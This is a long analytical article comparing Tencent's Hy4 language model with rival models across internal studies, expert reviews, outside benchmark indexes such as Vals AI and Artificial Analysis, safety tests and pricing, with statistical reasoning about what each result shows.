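The argument for such studies is that they test complete pieces of work. When it released Hy3 in July, Tencent wrote that it didn't think public benchmark scores "tell the full story". It had 270 experts compare Hy3 with GLM-5.1 on tasks from their own jobs, and Hy3 scored 2.67 out of 4 to GLM-5.1's 2.51. Tencent also named the areas where Hy3's lead was largest, which is more helpful to a user than a single average. These were the visible part of websites and apps, data storage, and the automated building and release of software.

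In *腾讯重金投入 AI 之后，混元 Hy4 preview 交出了什么* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 tested Hy4 preview by asking it to build a 3D game in which drones race through a harbour on a rainy night. The model worked for 1 hour and 39 minutes and wrote its own tests, including a simulation of four drones completing a race. It found and fixed several faults, such as computer-controlled drones that crashed into obstacles.

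The game's code ran in the model's tests, but the reviewers saw a blank screen when they opened the game. The game needed a local server, which had shut down when the model finished its work. After the reviewers reported the problem, the preview took another 20 minutes to produce a single file that opened with a double click.

In another trial, the preview checked six expense claims against company rules, a budget and several emails. It sent back a claim for a software subscription because the email presented as approval actually said not to buy anything before an IT review. It also calculated the cost per person of a client dinner and cut that claim to the permitted limit.

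The reviewers found one mistake. The preview applied rules that took effect on 15 August to a claim dated 12 August. The relevant limit was the same in both versions of the rules, so the amount was still correct. A program that checked only the amount would have given full credit, but an accountant would want to know about the error because the next rule change might affect the result.

Automatic grading can also be too strict. IntuitionLabs describes an independent developer's test of 36 requests in which the preview's only failure was a formatting error. A person could easily overlook such an error, but it might break a program that has to read the output, so the stricter verdict isn't always wrong.

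### What expert raters can miss

A long financial report is hard to rate because checking it takes much longer than reading it. A rater with half an hour can judge whether the argument is clear and the charts are useful, but may not have time to trace every figure to its source. Models that write fluently and format their work well can then score higher than they should.

DoNews tried Hy4 on this kind of work by asking it, in WorkBuddy, for an investment report on Tencent. The model worked for almost two hours, ran into several errors and used up the reporter's free quota. The report was very optimistic about the company. The reporter found it thorough and useful, with good charts, and thought it could pass for the work of a financial institution.

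One of its arguments concerned Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. The report put this at minus 13.8 billion yuan, after 51.4 billion yuan in advance payments for computing power. Without those payments, the figure would be plus 37.6 billion. The arithmetic is right, but a rater would need Tencent's accounts to verify the two inputs, and experience to judge whether it makes sense to exclude payments when the company may need to make similar ones again.

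The report also didn't mention that Tencent had just launched Hy4. When the reporter asked about this, the model's reply acknowledged the omission and included advice that analysts check company announcements up to the day before publication, but its conclusion didn't change. An expert who hadn't followed the news might have missed the gap and given the report a high score.

Blind raters can judge the reasoning behind a forecast on the day it is delivered, but they can't yet tell whether the forecast is right. The report contains a revenue forecast that the reporter expects to be able to check around March 2027.

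*FinSearchComp*, a test of financial search and reasoning, used experts differently. It had 70 professionals prepare and check 635 questions, then ran 21 models and products on them. Closed products came first in both parts of the test. xAI's Grok 4 led on global questions, and ByteDance's Doubao led on questions about Greater China. The country a model and its tools came from significantly affected the results. Tencent didn't specify in its release which markets its 579 tasks cover, and the choice of markets would matter a great deal in any comparison with American models.

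*FIRE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 questions about financial situations. Some have reference answers, and the open-ended ones have set marking criteria. The questions and grading code are public, so other people can test a new model on the same questions without recruiting hundreds of professionals, but the questions can also more easily end up in training data.

Fixed criteria cover only what their writers anticipated, whereas an experienced analyst can also object to an unexpected assumption in a model's answer. Tencent could combine the two methods by having outside professionals check the facts in each answer against a list before rating it overall. It could then publish both scores for each task, and enough of the tasks for others to repeat part of the study with closed models included.

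## Tencent's internal tests of office work, factual errors, games and research

Most of the other figures from Tencent's launch come from private tests, and its release names no rival model for any of them.

| Test | Subject | Tasks | Run by | Hy4's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy evaluation | Office work | 12 scenarios | Not stated | Average 83.18, pass rate 96.15%, first in 9 scenarios |
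| iRaB | Investment research | Not stated | Rabyte | 12.03 percentage points above the preview |
| GameDev | Game development | Not stated | Not stated | "19.1 percent" above the preview |
| GameLogic | Game development | Not stated | Not stated | "9.8 percent" above the preview |
| Search evaluations | Factual errors | Not stated | Tencent | Fewer errors than the preview |
| TenureTrail | Scientific research | 123 | Tencent | First among open-weight models |

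Only the WorkBuddy and TenureTrail results compare Hy4 with other companies' models. The rest can show progress since August but not where Hy4 ranks.

### Office work in WorkBuddy

Tencent says Hy4 ranked first in nine of twelve office scenarios "within the mainland Chinese market". It doesn't list the scenarios, define a pass or say whether people or a language model graded the work.

The 96.15 percent pass rate suggests that the number of tasks was a multiple of 26. No other total below 441 could produce that figure if every task counted once. One failure in 26 tasks would fit, as would six in 156, which would mean 13 tasks per scenario. If scores varied by about 15 points from task to task, the difference between two models over 13 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points, and another model could easily have taken some of the nine first places.

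The nine first places together are harder to explain by luck. If Hy4 and three rivals were equally good, Hy4 would come first in at least nine scenarios only about once in 2,500 tests. With a single equal rival, it would do so about 7 percent of the time. Tencent developed Hy4 and WorkBuddy together, which is a more likely explanation for the lead than luck. Running the same tasks in another company's office agent would show how much of the lead remains.

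The phrase about the Chinese market presumably excludes American closed models. DoNews describes the result as first place in China, which could include closed Chinese models such as ByteDance's Doubao. If Tencent tested such models, its claim about the Chinese market is broader than its claims about open-source models.

The pass rate looks saturated by the standard the Hunyuan team applied to GPQA Diamond, since no rival could beat it by 4 points. The average score leaves more room for improvement because an excellent spreadsheet can score higher than an adequate one.

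Chen saw that difference when asking Hy4 for a slide presentation on SpaceX's third-quarter results. The first version took about half an hour. The figures Chen checked were correct, so a grader who checked only those would have passed it, but the slides were packed with text. After Chen complained, Hy4 added pictures from SpaceX's own documents and made the presentation much better.

Hy4 also read through a WeChat group in about two minutes and summarised the work messages, including corrections that appeared only in an image. It could post comments in WeChat, but slowly, and Chen couldn't use the computer at the same time without risking an interruption.

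The financial newspaper 科创板日报 had Hy4 download Tencent's, Alibaba's and Baidu's financial reports since 2020 and compare the companies from four professional viewpoints, including those of an investment manager and a risk analyst. According to DoNews, the tester likened the result to an intern's first draft.

### Investment research

iRaB stands for Investment Research Agent Benchmark. Tencent calls the evaluation internal, but the financial AI company Rabyte ran it. That gives it some distance from Tencent, though the release doesn't explain the relationship between the two companies or who chose the tasks.

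Tencent published the gain of 12.03 percentage points without either model's score. If the scores are pass rates, a rise from 40 to 52.03 percent would eliminate a fifth of the failures, while a rise from 80 to 92.03 percent would eliminate three fifths. With scores near 50 percent and one attempt per task, the test would need about 130 tasks to distinguish a gain of this size from chance.

### Factual errors

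A language model "hallucinates" when it states something plausible but false or unsupported by its sources. Tencent tried to reduce these errors by improving how Hy4 finds current information, combines sources and checks that the facts agree. Tencent's English release and a Chinese news report give different hallucination rates.

| Measure | Hy4 preview | Hy4 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
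| Hallucination rate, English release | 12.95% | 7.2% | 44% |
| Hallucination rate, Chinese report | 15.76% | 5.45% | 65% |
| Errors from guessing, both accounts | 23.1% | 5.6% | 76% |

凤凰网科技 published the Chinese figures at 13:27 Beijing time on 4 November and attributed them to a search test that Tencent had built. Tencent posted its English release at 16:06 and edited the page at 21:45. The English text, as distributed by the press-release service WebWire, refers only to "internal evaluations". Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) repeated the English pair of figures the next day and noted that they were not an independent validation.

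The English release gives a lower error rate for the preview than the Chinese report does, and a higher one for Hy4. The two pairs of rates more likely come from different tests, or from different kinds of error in the same test, than from a simple correction. Tencent may have corrected its figures between the two publications, but a stricter grader would normally raise both rates, and a late rerun of Hy4 alone would leave the preview's rate unchanged. This is an inference, since neither publication explains the discrepancy.

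A model can have different hallucination rates for different kinds of error. *AI大語言模型幻覺控制能力深度評測報告* (2025), a study of 37 models by the University of Hong Kong's business school, distinguishes factual hallucinations, which contradict the real world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the context the model received. A model that misreports a figure from a user's document has produced a faithfulness hallucination, even if the figure it gives is true.

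The guessing figures and the hallucination rates must be percentages of different totals, because guesses can't account for 23.1 percent of the preview's answers if only 12.95 or 15.76 percent contain any hallucination. Tencent may mean that guessing caused 23.1 percent of the preview's errors. In that case, based on the English hallucination rates, guessing would have caused errors in about 3 percent of the preview's answers and 0.4 percent of Hy4's. Tencent may instead have measured guessing on a separate set of questions that lacked necessary information.

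DoNews also reports a much less flattering result from the outside evaluator Artificial Analysis. In its test of reliable knowledge, when Hy4 can't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 89 percent of the time instead of declining. That is compatible with a 7.2 percent hallucination rate, because the 89 percent covers only the questions Hy4 can't answer correctly. At that rate, Hy4 would give about 7 wrong answers per 100 questions if it could answer 92 correctly, and about 45 if it could answer only 50.

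Better search could therefore lower Hy4's error rate by reducing the number of questions it can't answer, even if it is no more likely to respond "I don't know" to the rest. Users have more reason for caution when the model answers from memory.

Chen reports that when a regional block kept Hy4 from one of the SpaceX files, the model searched for the information elsewhere and mentioned the problem in its answer. In another review, DoNews asked Hy4 to find small objects in a crowded picture of an inn. It drew 67 numbered boxes and made a table of 15 categories, but mixed up some of the numbers, an error that a search engine wouldn't have prevented. Box 53, for example, surrounded a vine, but the table listed it as a copper bell.

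### Game development

Tencent says Hy4 can now build games with complex rules and several players. In its release, Tencent doesn't describe the tasks in GameDev and GameLogic or how it scored them, and Dotson notes that the baselines are still internal.

Without a baseline, "19.1 percent" could mean a relative gain, which multiplies the preview's score by 1.191, or a gain in percentage points, which adds 19.1 to it. The preview scores below are invented to show the difference.

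| Invented preview score | Hy4 after a relative gain of 19.1% | Hy4 after a gain of 19.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| 40 | 47.6 | 59.1 |
| 60 | 71.5 | 79.1 |

From a score of 20, a relative gain would add less than 4 points, which could easily be due to chance on a small test. The GameLogic gain is ambiguous in the same way. From a hypothetical score of 40, Hy4 would reach 43.9 if the gain is relative, or 49.8 if it is in percentage points.

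Tencent probably means a relative gain, since it uses "percentage-point" for iRaB in the same release. If the preview scored below 100, a relative gain is smaller than a gain of the same number of percentage points. Neither test includes a rival model, so even the larger gain wouldn't show that Hy4 builds better games than Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3.

### Scientific research

TenureTrail has 123 "executable" tasks from seven disciplines. "Executable" probably means that a model must produce code or calculations that a computer can run. Tencent reports that Hy4's performance was superior in mathematical construction, physical modelling, environmental and earth sciences, systems engineering, and social and economic decisions. Chen says Hy4 ranked first among open-source models.

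The result is hard to assess without the margin. If models pass or fail each task and score near 50 percent, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 6 points over 123 tasks. Each discipline has fewer than 18 tasks on average, so the standard error there would be about 17 points. A lead in a single discipline would therefore have to be very large to be convincing.

Tencent admits that Hy4 trails the best closed models in visual question answering. Hy4 also trails them in advanced mathematics, long software projects and improving AI models. Its first place on TenureTrail is consistent with this gap because that ranking is only among open-weight models.

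Tencent also described research that Hy4 carried out. In one experiment, the model found and removed bottlenecks in the system Tencent uses to pretrain smaller models with the same architecture. This raised training throughput by 20.1 percent, enough to shorten a 30-day training run to about 25 days. In another, Hy4 aligned two-dimensional tissue slices containing about 6.99 million cells and reconstructed a mouse embryo in 3D in an hour and a half, without human intervention, 凤凰网科技 reports.

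Outsiders can check two other projects because Tencent released the resulting models. Hy4 developed both with Hyra 2.0, Tencent's harness for AI research.

HyCell represents individual cells in a form that other programs can analyse. It has 16 million parameters, about one fourteenth as many as Stack, a leading model for the same purpose. Chen reports that HyCell matched Stack's overall performance on seven cell atlases that HyCell hadn't seen in training.

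HyPDE predicts how physical systems change over time. Tencent compared it with Walrus, another leading model, on 13 sets of simulation data. HyPDE had the lower error on nine sets when predicting a single step, on ten for the first 20 steps and on eight for steps 21 to 60. Two equally good models would split the sets at least as unevenly as ten to three about 9 percent of the time, so even that result is weak evidence that HyPDE is better in general.

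Both projects are good evidence that Hy4 can contribute to research when it has a specialised harness. They don't show that it does this better than other language models, because Tencent didn't report giving any other model the same assignment in Hyra 2.0.

### Cybersecurity and biology tests

Tencent published a system card, a document about a model's safety tests and known risks, when it released the weights on 20 November. 凤凰网科技 reports that the card covers Tencent's methods, results and remaining risks, but its article doesn't give the results. The findings below come from Tencent's account at launch, two weeks earlier, and the card may contain more.

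Tencent limited Hy4's cybersecurity training to defensive material. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company filtered out content on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing (probing a system for ways in). Moonshot had restricted the offensive abilities of its newest model a month earlier.

According to Chen, the remaining data covered repairing vulnerabilities and writing proofs of concept, which are small programs that demonstrate a flaw. Defenders need these to confirm a flaw is real, but attackers can use the same skill. General programming ability can also make up for some of the removed data. In ifanr's trial, Hy4 used a reverse-engineering tool to rebuild the Flighty app, even though Tencent had removed reverse engineering from its training.

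Two of Tencent's own security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, tested the model and found no significant risks in the offensive abilities they examined, according to Radar Digital, which doesn't give the tasks, the scores or the threshold for a significant risk.

In a safety test, a low score makes the model look safer, so a short time limit or an unsuitable harness that lowers the score would make Hy4 look safer than it is. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model further, including on the material Tencent removed, and a test of the released version doesn't cover what the model might be able to do after that training.

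Tencent's in-house experts reviewed records of Hy4 working on open-ended experimental design in biology. They found that it understood basic biology well but had limited ability to turn that knowledge into workable experiments, where it clearly trailed the leading models. Tencent found no evidence that Hy4 makes it significantly easier to cause biological or chemical harm.

That conclusion is plausible for a model that plans experiments poorly, but Chen doesn't report how many records the experts read or whether they tried to get the model's best work. The finding also can't be assumed to apply to Hy4's successor, because Tencent could fix this weakness as it improves its models' research skills.

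## How outside evaluators rank Hy4

Vals AI measured the preview of Hy4 at 55 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It later ranked the final version 13th of 33 models and fourth among open-weight models, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Hy4 had beaten all three in Tencent's finance study. Artificial Analysis also ranked Hy4 behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Only Agent Arena ranked it first among Chinese models.

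### How Vals AI builds its index

The Vals Index is a composite of eight tests of agent work in finance, coding, law and tax. Vals AI weights each field by the matching sector's share of the American economy, according to Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026):

Index = (8.0 × finance + 5.6 × coding + 1.2 × law + 0.5 × tax) / 15.3

Finance makes up 52 percent of the index, coding 37 percent, law 8 percent and tax 3 percent. Every test within a field counts equally.

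Of the two finance tests, Finance Agent covers the core tasks of a financial analyst and EMB covers building financial models in Excel. The coding tests require the model to work in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0), build complete web applications (Vibe Code Bench) and rewrite working programs in another language (Code Migration). The legal tests cover research with citations and drafting long documents. The tax test consists of difficult questions about American corporate tax.

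Six of the eight tests are private, so their questions are unlikely to have leaked into anyone's training data. Vals AI itself calls the weights it gives the tests a vast oversimplification of how AI might affect the economy. A company that only wants a programming assistant would do better to look at the coding scores.

### Hy4's score and rank

Hy4 scored 59.35 percent when Vals AI first tested it, up from 53.21 percent for the preview, according to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*. The best closed model at the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 11.5 points higher.

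Vals AI later changed how it grades Vibe Code Bench, which lowered the scores. The table gives both sets.

| Model | Score before the change | Score on 25 November | Rank on 25 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 71.31 | 70.06 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70.85 | 69.45 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.18 | 68.70 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 67.66 | 66.36 | 8 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 63.20 | 61.66 | 14 |
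| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 62.52 | 60.88 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (17 October version) | 61.26 | 59.66 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59.73 | 58.40 | 18 |
| Hy4 | 59.35 | 57.87 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (2 September version) | 59.05 | 57.47 | 21 |
| Hy4 preview | 53.21 | 51.28 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.96 | 50.95 | 32 |

*The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* (Vals AI, 2026) still showed the older scores on 16 November, when it listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 71.31. Vals AI regraded the applications the models had already built under new rules, which pass an application on a test only if every step succeeds. The drop in Hy4's index implies that its Vibe Code Bench score fell by about 12 points, from 81 to 69. Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 13 points on that benchmark, so the stricter grading didn't hurt Hy4 more than its main rival.

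Hy4 fell from 13th to 20th place because seven newer models entered above it within three weeks, not because of the grading. The new entrants include Claude Fable 5.2, two GPT-6.2 models and Alibaba's Qwen 4 Max. Vals AI doesn't describe any of the seven as open-weight, so Hy4 still appears to be fourth among open-weight models. It is also slightly ahead of Qwen3.8 Max.

### The jump on Terminal-Bench 4.0

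Hy4's largest gain over the preview came on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where its score rose from 8.08 to 39.39 percent. This test accounts for 3.8 of the 6.1 points Hy4 gained on the whole index.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks from software, science, security, hardware and other fields, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. The two scores correspond to 16 and 78 successes in 198 attempts, which would be three attempts at each task. Kimi K3's score of 17.17 percent also corresponds to a whole number of successes, 34 of 198.

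If all 198 attempts were independent, the standard error of Hy4's score would be √(0.394 × 0.606/198), or about 3.5 percentage points. But a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. If all three attempts at a task always ended the same way, there would in effect be only 66 trials, and the standard error would rise to 6.0 points. The true standard error lies between these two values. For the preview, the same calculation gives 1.9 to 3.4 points. Even with the larger errors, the 31-point gap between the two scores is about 4.5 times the standard error of the difference, so chance can't explain it.

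Time limits probably don't explain much of it either, although they may have lowered the preview's score on version 2.1. Terminal-Bench now allows eight hours for every task, and its maintainers write that leading models rarely or never run out of time. If Vals AI kept that limit, the preview should have had enough time even if it worked slowly.

Services cap the number of tokens a model may write in one response, so overlong reasoning can also get a model cut off before it acts. The maintainers list these cut-offs and refusals as the main errors left in version 4.0. Anthropic's Sonnet 5, for example, had trouble staying within its cap and used 21.6 billion tokens in its run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. A run of that size scored only 12.4 percent in the ranking reproduced in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. The preview's overlong reasoning may have made it fail tasks in the same way,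 but Vals AI hasn't published how often this happened.

Because errors accumulate over a long task, a moderate improvement in reliability could also produce a large increase in score. If an agent can't recover from mistakes, raising its success rate per step from 95 to 98.2 percent would raise its completion rate on 50-step tasks from about 8 to about 40 percent, close to the two Tencent scores. Moonshot's model improved even more between versions, from 17.17 percent for Kimi K3 to 63.64 percent for K3.1 Pro.

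Hy4's 39.39 percent was the second-best result for an open-weight model, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 but 24 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis also scored Kimi highly in its own run of the test, at 67.2 percent, the highest score of any model it had tested.

### Artificial Analysis

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis covers more subjects than the Vals Index. Version 5 has nine tests in four categories, listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

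| Category | Test | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Prepare spreadsheets, presentations and memos for realistic business projects |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across simulated business software |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Reason over long professional documents |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete complex work in a terminal |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes that a project's maintainer would accept |
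| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research workflows in a terminal |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts without inventing answers |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam |

DoNews reports that Hy4 scored 35 on this index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. If Kimi's score didn't change between the two reports, the top closed models score about 57 or 58, which is 22 or 23 points above Hy4.

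Points on the two indexes aren't equivalent, but we can compare the gaps within each one. Hy4 trails the leader by about a third more than Kimi does on the Vals Index, and by about twice as much as Kimi does on the Intelligence Index.

The broader range of subjects may be the reason. Four of the nine tests cover science or general knowledge, which the Vals Index leaves out. One of the four, AA-Omniscience, penalises guessing, which Hy4 tends to do. Terminal-Bench 4.0 probably contributes too. If Hy4 scored about 39 percent there, as it did when Vals AI tested it, and all nine tests counted equally, Terminal-Bench would account for about 3 of the 11 points between Hy4 and Kimi.

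The gap is presumably narrower on FrontierCode 2.0, where Hy4's 31 percent was reportedly the best result from a Chinese model. Artificial Analysis uses 132 tasks in its version of the test. If the 31 percent comes from that version, Hy4 solved 41 tasks and the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a Chinese model that scored a few points lower could easily be just as good.

Artificial Analysis has also tested Hy3. Tencent reported a score of 70.8 percent for Hy3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Artificial Analysis' *Hy3* gives 64.4 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 30-point gap that Vals AI found for the preview therefore doesn't mean that Tencent's scores are generally far too high.

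Hy3 scored 0.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which would be one success in 198 attempts. Hy4, which came four months later, scored almost 40 percent.

### Agent Arena

Agent Arena assesses each user session on whether the model completed the task, how satisfied the user was, how well the model followed instructions and how reliably it used its tools. By 6 November, Arena had more than 12,000 such sessions, 凤凰网 reports.

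Hy4's overall score was +5.4 percent, which measures net improvement, not the share of tasks it completed. The preview had scored +1.1 percent and ranked 25th. The final version entered at +4.7 percent in 14th place and soon rose to 13th.

Arena had earlier published separate results for several aspects of the work.

| Aspect | Hy4's score | Hy4's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Users confirm that the task succeeded | +8.7% | 11 |
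| Hy4 adjusts after a user's correction | +5.7% | 14 |
| Users praise the work more than they complain | +3.8% | 18 |
| Terminal commands run reliably | +6.2% | 20 |

The preview ranked 41st for terminal commands, so Hy4 improved greatly there, as it did on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Terminal commands were still the weakest of its four ranks. Hy4 does best on finishing tasks, the measure closest to what most users want.

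Hy4 ranked 13th among models, but Tencent ranked fifth among AI developers because the 12 models above Hy4 all came from four other companies. No other Chinese company was in the top five.

An advantage of Arena's ranking is that Tencent chose neither the tasks nor the judges, but different models may receive different tasks. If people give harder tasks to models they expect to be good, those models' scores will be lower, and a new model may attract users who are simply curious. A ranking of agents also doesn't show how people would rate Hy4 in ordinary conversation, which Arena's better-known text leaderboard measures.

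Arena still labelled Hy4 proprietary on 6 November because Tencent hadn't released the weights. Tencent released them two weeks later, which made Hy4 a contender for first place among open-weight models on Arena.

### Price and the cost of long reasoning

At launch, Hy4 cost about $0.90 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens, according to Radar Digital. Vals AI used list prices of $0.83 and $2.50. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10.

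A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill, because developers charge for a model's reasoning as output. Suppose a user sends 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents, and Kimi writes 4,000 tokens in reply, including its reasoning. The input costs 2 cents and the output 4 cents, for a total of 6 cents. If Hy4 also writes 4,000 tokens, the total is about 2 cents at its launch price. But if Hy4 reasons at great length and writes 18,900 tokens, the total also reaches 6 cents, and at the same writing speed the user waits almost five times as long.

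Inkling 2 Small, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, is priced at $0.30 for input tokens and $1 for output tokens, less than half of Hy4's prices. But Vals AI paid $3.51 per test for Inkling, about twice as much as for Hy4, because Inkling used six times as many tokens.

| Model | Vals Index on 25 November | Cost per test | Tokens per test | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
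| Claude Fable 5.2 | 70.06 | $17.94 | 31.3 million | 44 min |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 66.36 | $10.68 | 7.2 million | 52 min |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 65.07 | $3.18 | 8.4 million | 42 min |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60.88 | $6.44 | 20.1 million | 64 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.66 | $0.66 | 43.9 million | 40 min |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.40 | $8.52 | 28.2 million | 64 min |
| Muse Ember | 58.07 | $0.15 | 23.1 million | 15 min |
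| Hy4 | 57.87 | $1.72 | 17.5 million | 52 min |
| Inkling 2 Small | 54.28 | $3.51 | 108.4 million | 51 min |
| Hy4 preview | 51.28 | $1.57 | 19.2 million | 59 min |
| Hy4 flash | 49.16 | $0.07 | 9.3 million | 17 min |

In these tests, Hy4 cost about a quarter as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro and a fifth as much as GLM-5.3, so its reasoning didn't cancel its price advantage. It also used fewer tokens than either and finished sooner. *姚顺雨带队近一年，腾讯混元追上来了吗？* (2026), a review from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, also found Hy4 faster than Kimi, by 28 minutes on a task to build a 3D engine.

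In August, Tencent admitted that the preview's reasoning was too long. The final version used 9 percent fewer tokens on the Vals Index and took 13 percent less time, so the problem may have become milder. The token counts are only a rough guide to how long the model reasoned. At the full input price, 17.5 million tokens would cost more than $14, so most of them must have been text the model had already read in earlier steps, which services usually bill at a large discount. Despite using fewer tokens, Hy4 cost 15 cents more per test than the preview.

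DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher than Hy4 for less than 40 percent of the cost, even though it used two and a half times as many tokens. Tencent's cloud service, TokenHub, is selling Hy4 at half price until 31 December. If the discount covers every kind of token, Hy4 would cost about $0.86 per test, still more than DeepSeek's $0.66. Meta's Muse Ember also scored higher than Hy4 and cost even less than DeepSeek.

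Hy4 was on Agent Arena's Pareto frontier, which means that no other model there scored higher without also costing more. Its median cost was $0.57 per task, compared with about $1.47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is cheaper than Hy4 but scored lower on Arena's tasks. For tasks like those in the Vals Index, however, DeepSeek is the better buy.

### Why Tencent and Vals AI disagree

Vals AI ranks three open-weight models above Hy4. Tencent's finance study ranks Hy4 above all three, as does Tencent's benchmark chart, according to ifanr. The finance study and Vals AI both used the 17 October version of DeepSeek's model, so an outdated version of that model doesn't explain the difference in rankings.

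Part of the disagreement is too small to matter. GLM-5.3 led Hy4 by 0.38 points on the Vals Index before the change in grading. The uncertainty in Hy4's Terminal-Bench score alone gives its index score a standard error of 0.4 to 0.7 points, so the two models are indistinguishable. DeepSeek's lead of 1.9 points is less likely to be chance. But Hy4's lead over DeepSeek in the finance study was just short of statistical significance, so given both results, the two models could be nearly equal in ability.

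Kimi K3.1 Pro is the difficult case. Tencent's raters put it far behind Hy4, and Vals AI put it 3.17 points ahead.

#### The mix of tasks

The next table breaks down Kimi's lead over Hy4 on the Vals Index by test, using scores from before the grading change. Hy4's Code Migration score is calculated from its other scores and the index formula. A minus sign means Hy4 did better on that test.

| Test | Weight | Hy4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to Kimi's lead |
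|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2.1 | 26.1% | 64.70 | 61.49 | −0.84 |
| EMB v1.1 | 26.1% | 66.18 | 70.00 | +1.00 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12.2% | 39.39 | 63.64 | +2.96 |
| Vibe Code Bench v1.1 | 12.2% | 81.01 | 84.89 | +0.47 |
| Code Migration v1.1 | 12.2% | 59.1 | 59.7 | +0.07 |
| Legal Research Bench | 3.9% | 41.35 | 37.50 | −0.15 |
| HLAB-Vals-1.1 | 3.9% | 12.50 | 11.67 | −0.03 |
| Tax Agent Bench | 3.3% | 34.40 | 24.87 | −0.31 |

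Almost all of Kimi's lead comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Without that test, it would be about half a point. If finance, coding, law and tax each counted for a quarter of the index, Hy4 would lead by half a point, even with Terminal-Bench included. A chart with few long terminal tasks could therefore show Hy4 ahead without being wrong or unfair.

DeepSeek and GLM both scored lower than Hy4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so their leads over Hy4 on the index must come from the other seven tests. The Excel test is the most likely place for Hy4 to have lost ground, because it ranked 28th of 38 models there and the test counts for more than a quarter of the index.

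The mix of tasks doesn't fully explain Tencent's finance result. Hy4 and Kimi are almost level on Vals AI's two finance tests, averaging 65.4 and 65.7. Hy4 is better at analyst work, leading by 3 points on Finance Agent, while Kimi is better at building Excel models. If Tencent's 579 tasks were mainly research reports, Hy4 should have won, but a 3-point lead doesn't suggest a margin as wide as the one in Tencent's study. Hy4's training on similar financial tasks may account for some of the rest.

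Hy4 did better than Kimi on both legal tests and on American corporate tax, so the American focus of the Vals Index does not put Hy4 at a disadvantage against Kimi.

#### The harness

Hy4 also beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Agent Arena, which Tencent doesn't run, so Tencent's own software can't explain all of Hy4's wins over Kimi. If Tencent ran its finance study in WorkBuddy, its own harness, that software could still explain part of Hy4's lead in that study.

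#### Reasoning and output limits

Vals AI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro at maximum reasoning effort with a limit of 262,000 tokens per response. It ran Hy4 through OpenRouter with a limit of 64,000 tokens and didn't state the reasoning effort. If Hy4 sometimes reached that limit before it finished reasoning, its score is lower than it would have been with Kimi's limit.

Hy4 failed 120 of its 198 Terminal-Bench attempts. Seven more successes would have put it ahead of GLM-5.3 on the index, about 31 would have brought it level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 52 would have put it ahead of Kimi. The cap could plausibly explain why Hy4 ranks behind GLM-5.3, but to explain why it ranks behind Kimi, the cap would have to have caused more than two fifths of all its failures.

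Agent Arena ranked Hy4 above Kimi K3.1 Pro even with Kimi at its "Max" setting. Tencent may have run Kimi at a lower setting in its own tests, which would have helped Hy4, but the launch release doesn't give the setting.

The service that hosts a model can also affect its score. When Vals AI ran the same open-weight models through several hosts, each host's overall accuracy was within the margin of error of the developer's own service. Scores on individual tests varied more. Kimi K3 scored 75.8 percent on legal work through its developer, Moonshot, and 60.6 percent through Baseten. Using OpenRouter therefore probably didn't change Hy4's overall score much, but it could have affected the score on one of the eight tests.

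#### The same pattern in other Tencent models

In August, Tencent's engineers rated the Hy4 preview slightly above both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Vals AI also scored the preview about level with Kimi K3 (53.21 to 52.96), but it scored GLM-5.3 more than 6 points higher. Tencent reported internal scores for Hy4 flash slightly above the preview's, but on the Vals Index Hy4 flash is 2 points below the preview. It costs less than a twentieth as much to run as the preview.

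Tencent's models tend to rank somewhat better in its own tests than on the Vals Index. Task selection, a familiar harness and weaker settings for rivals would all improve their ranking in Tencent's tests. Vals AI could cheaply test one of these possible causes by rerunning Hy4 on the 66 terminal tasks with Kimi's output limit, if a host offers it. Tencent could help test another by running Kimi K3.1 Pro at maximum effort on its financial tasks and publishing the settings.
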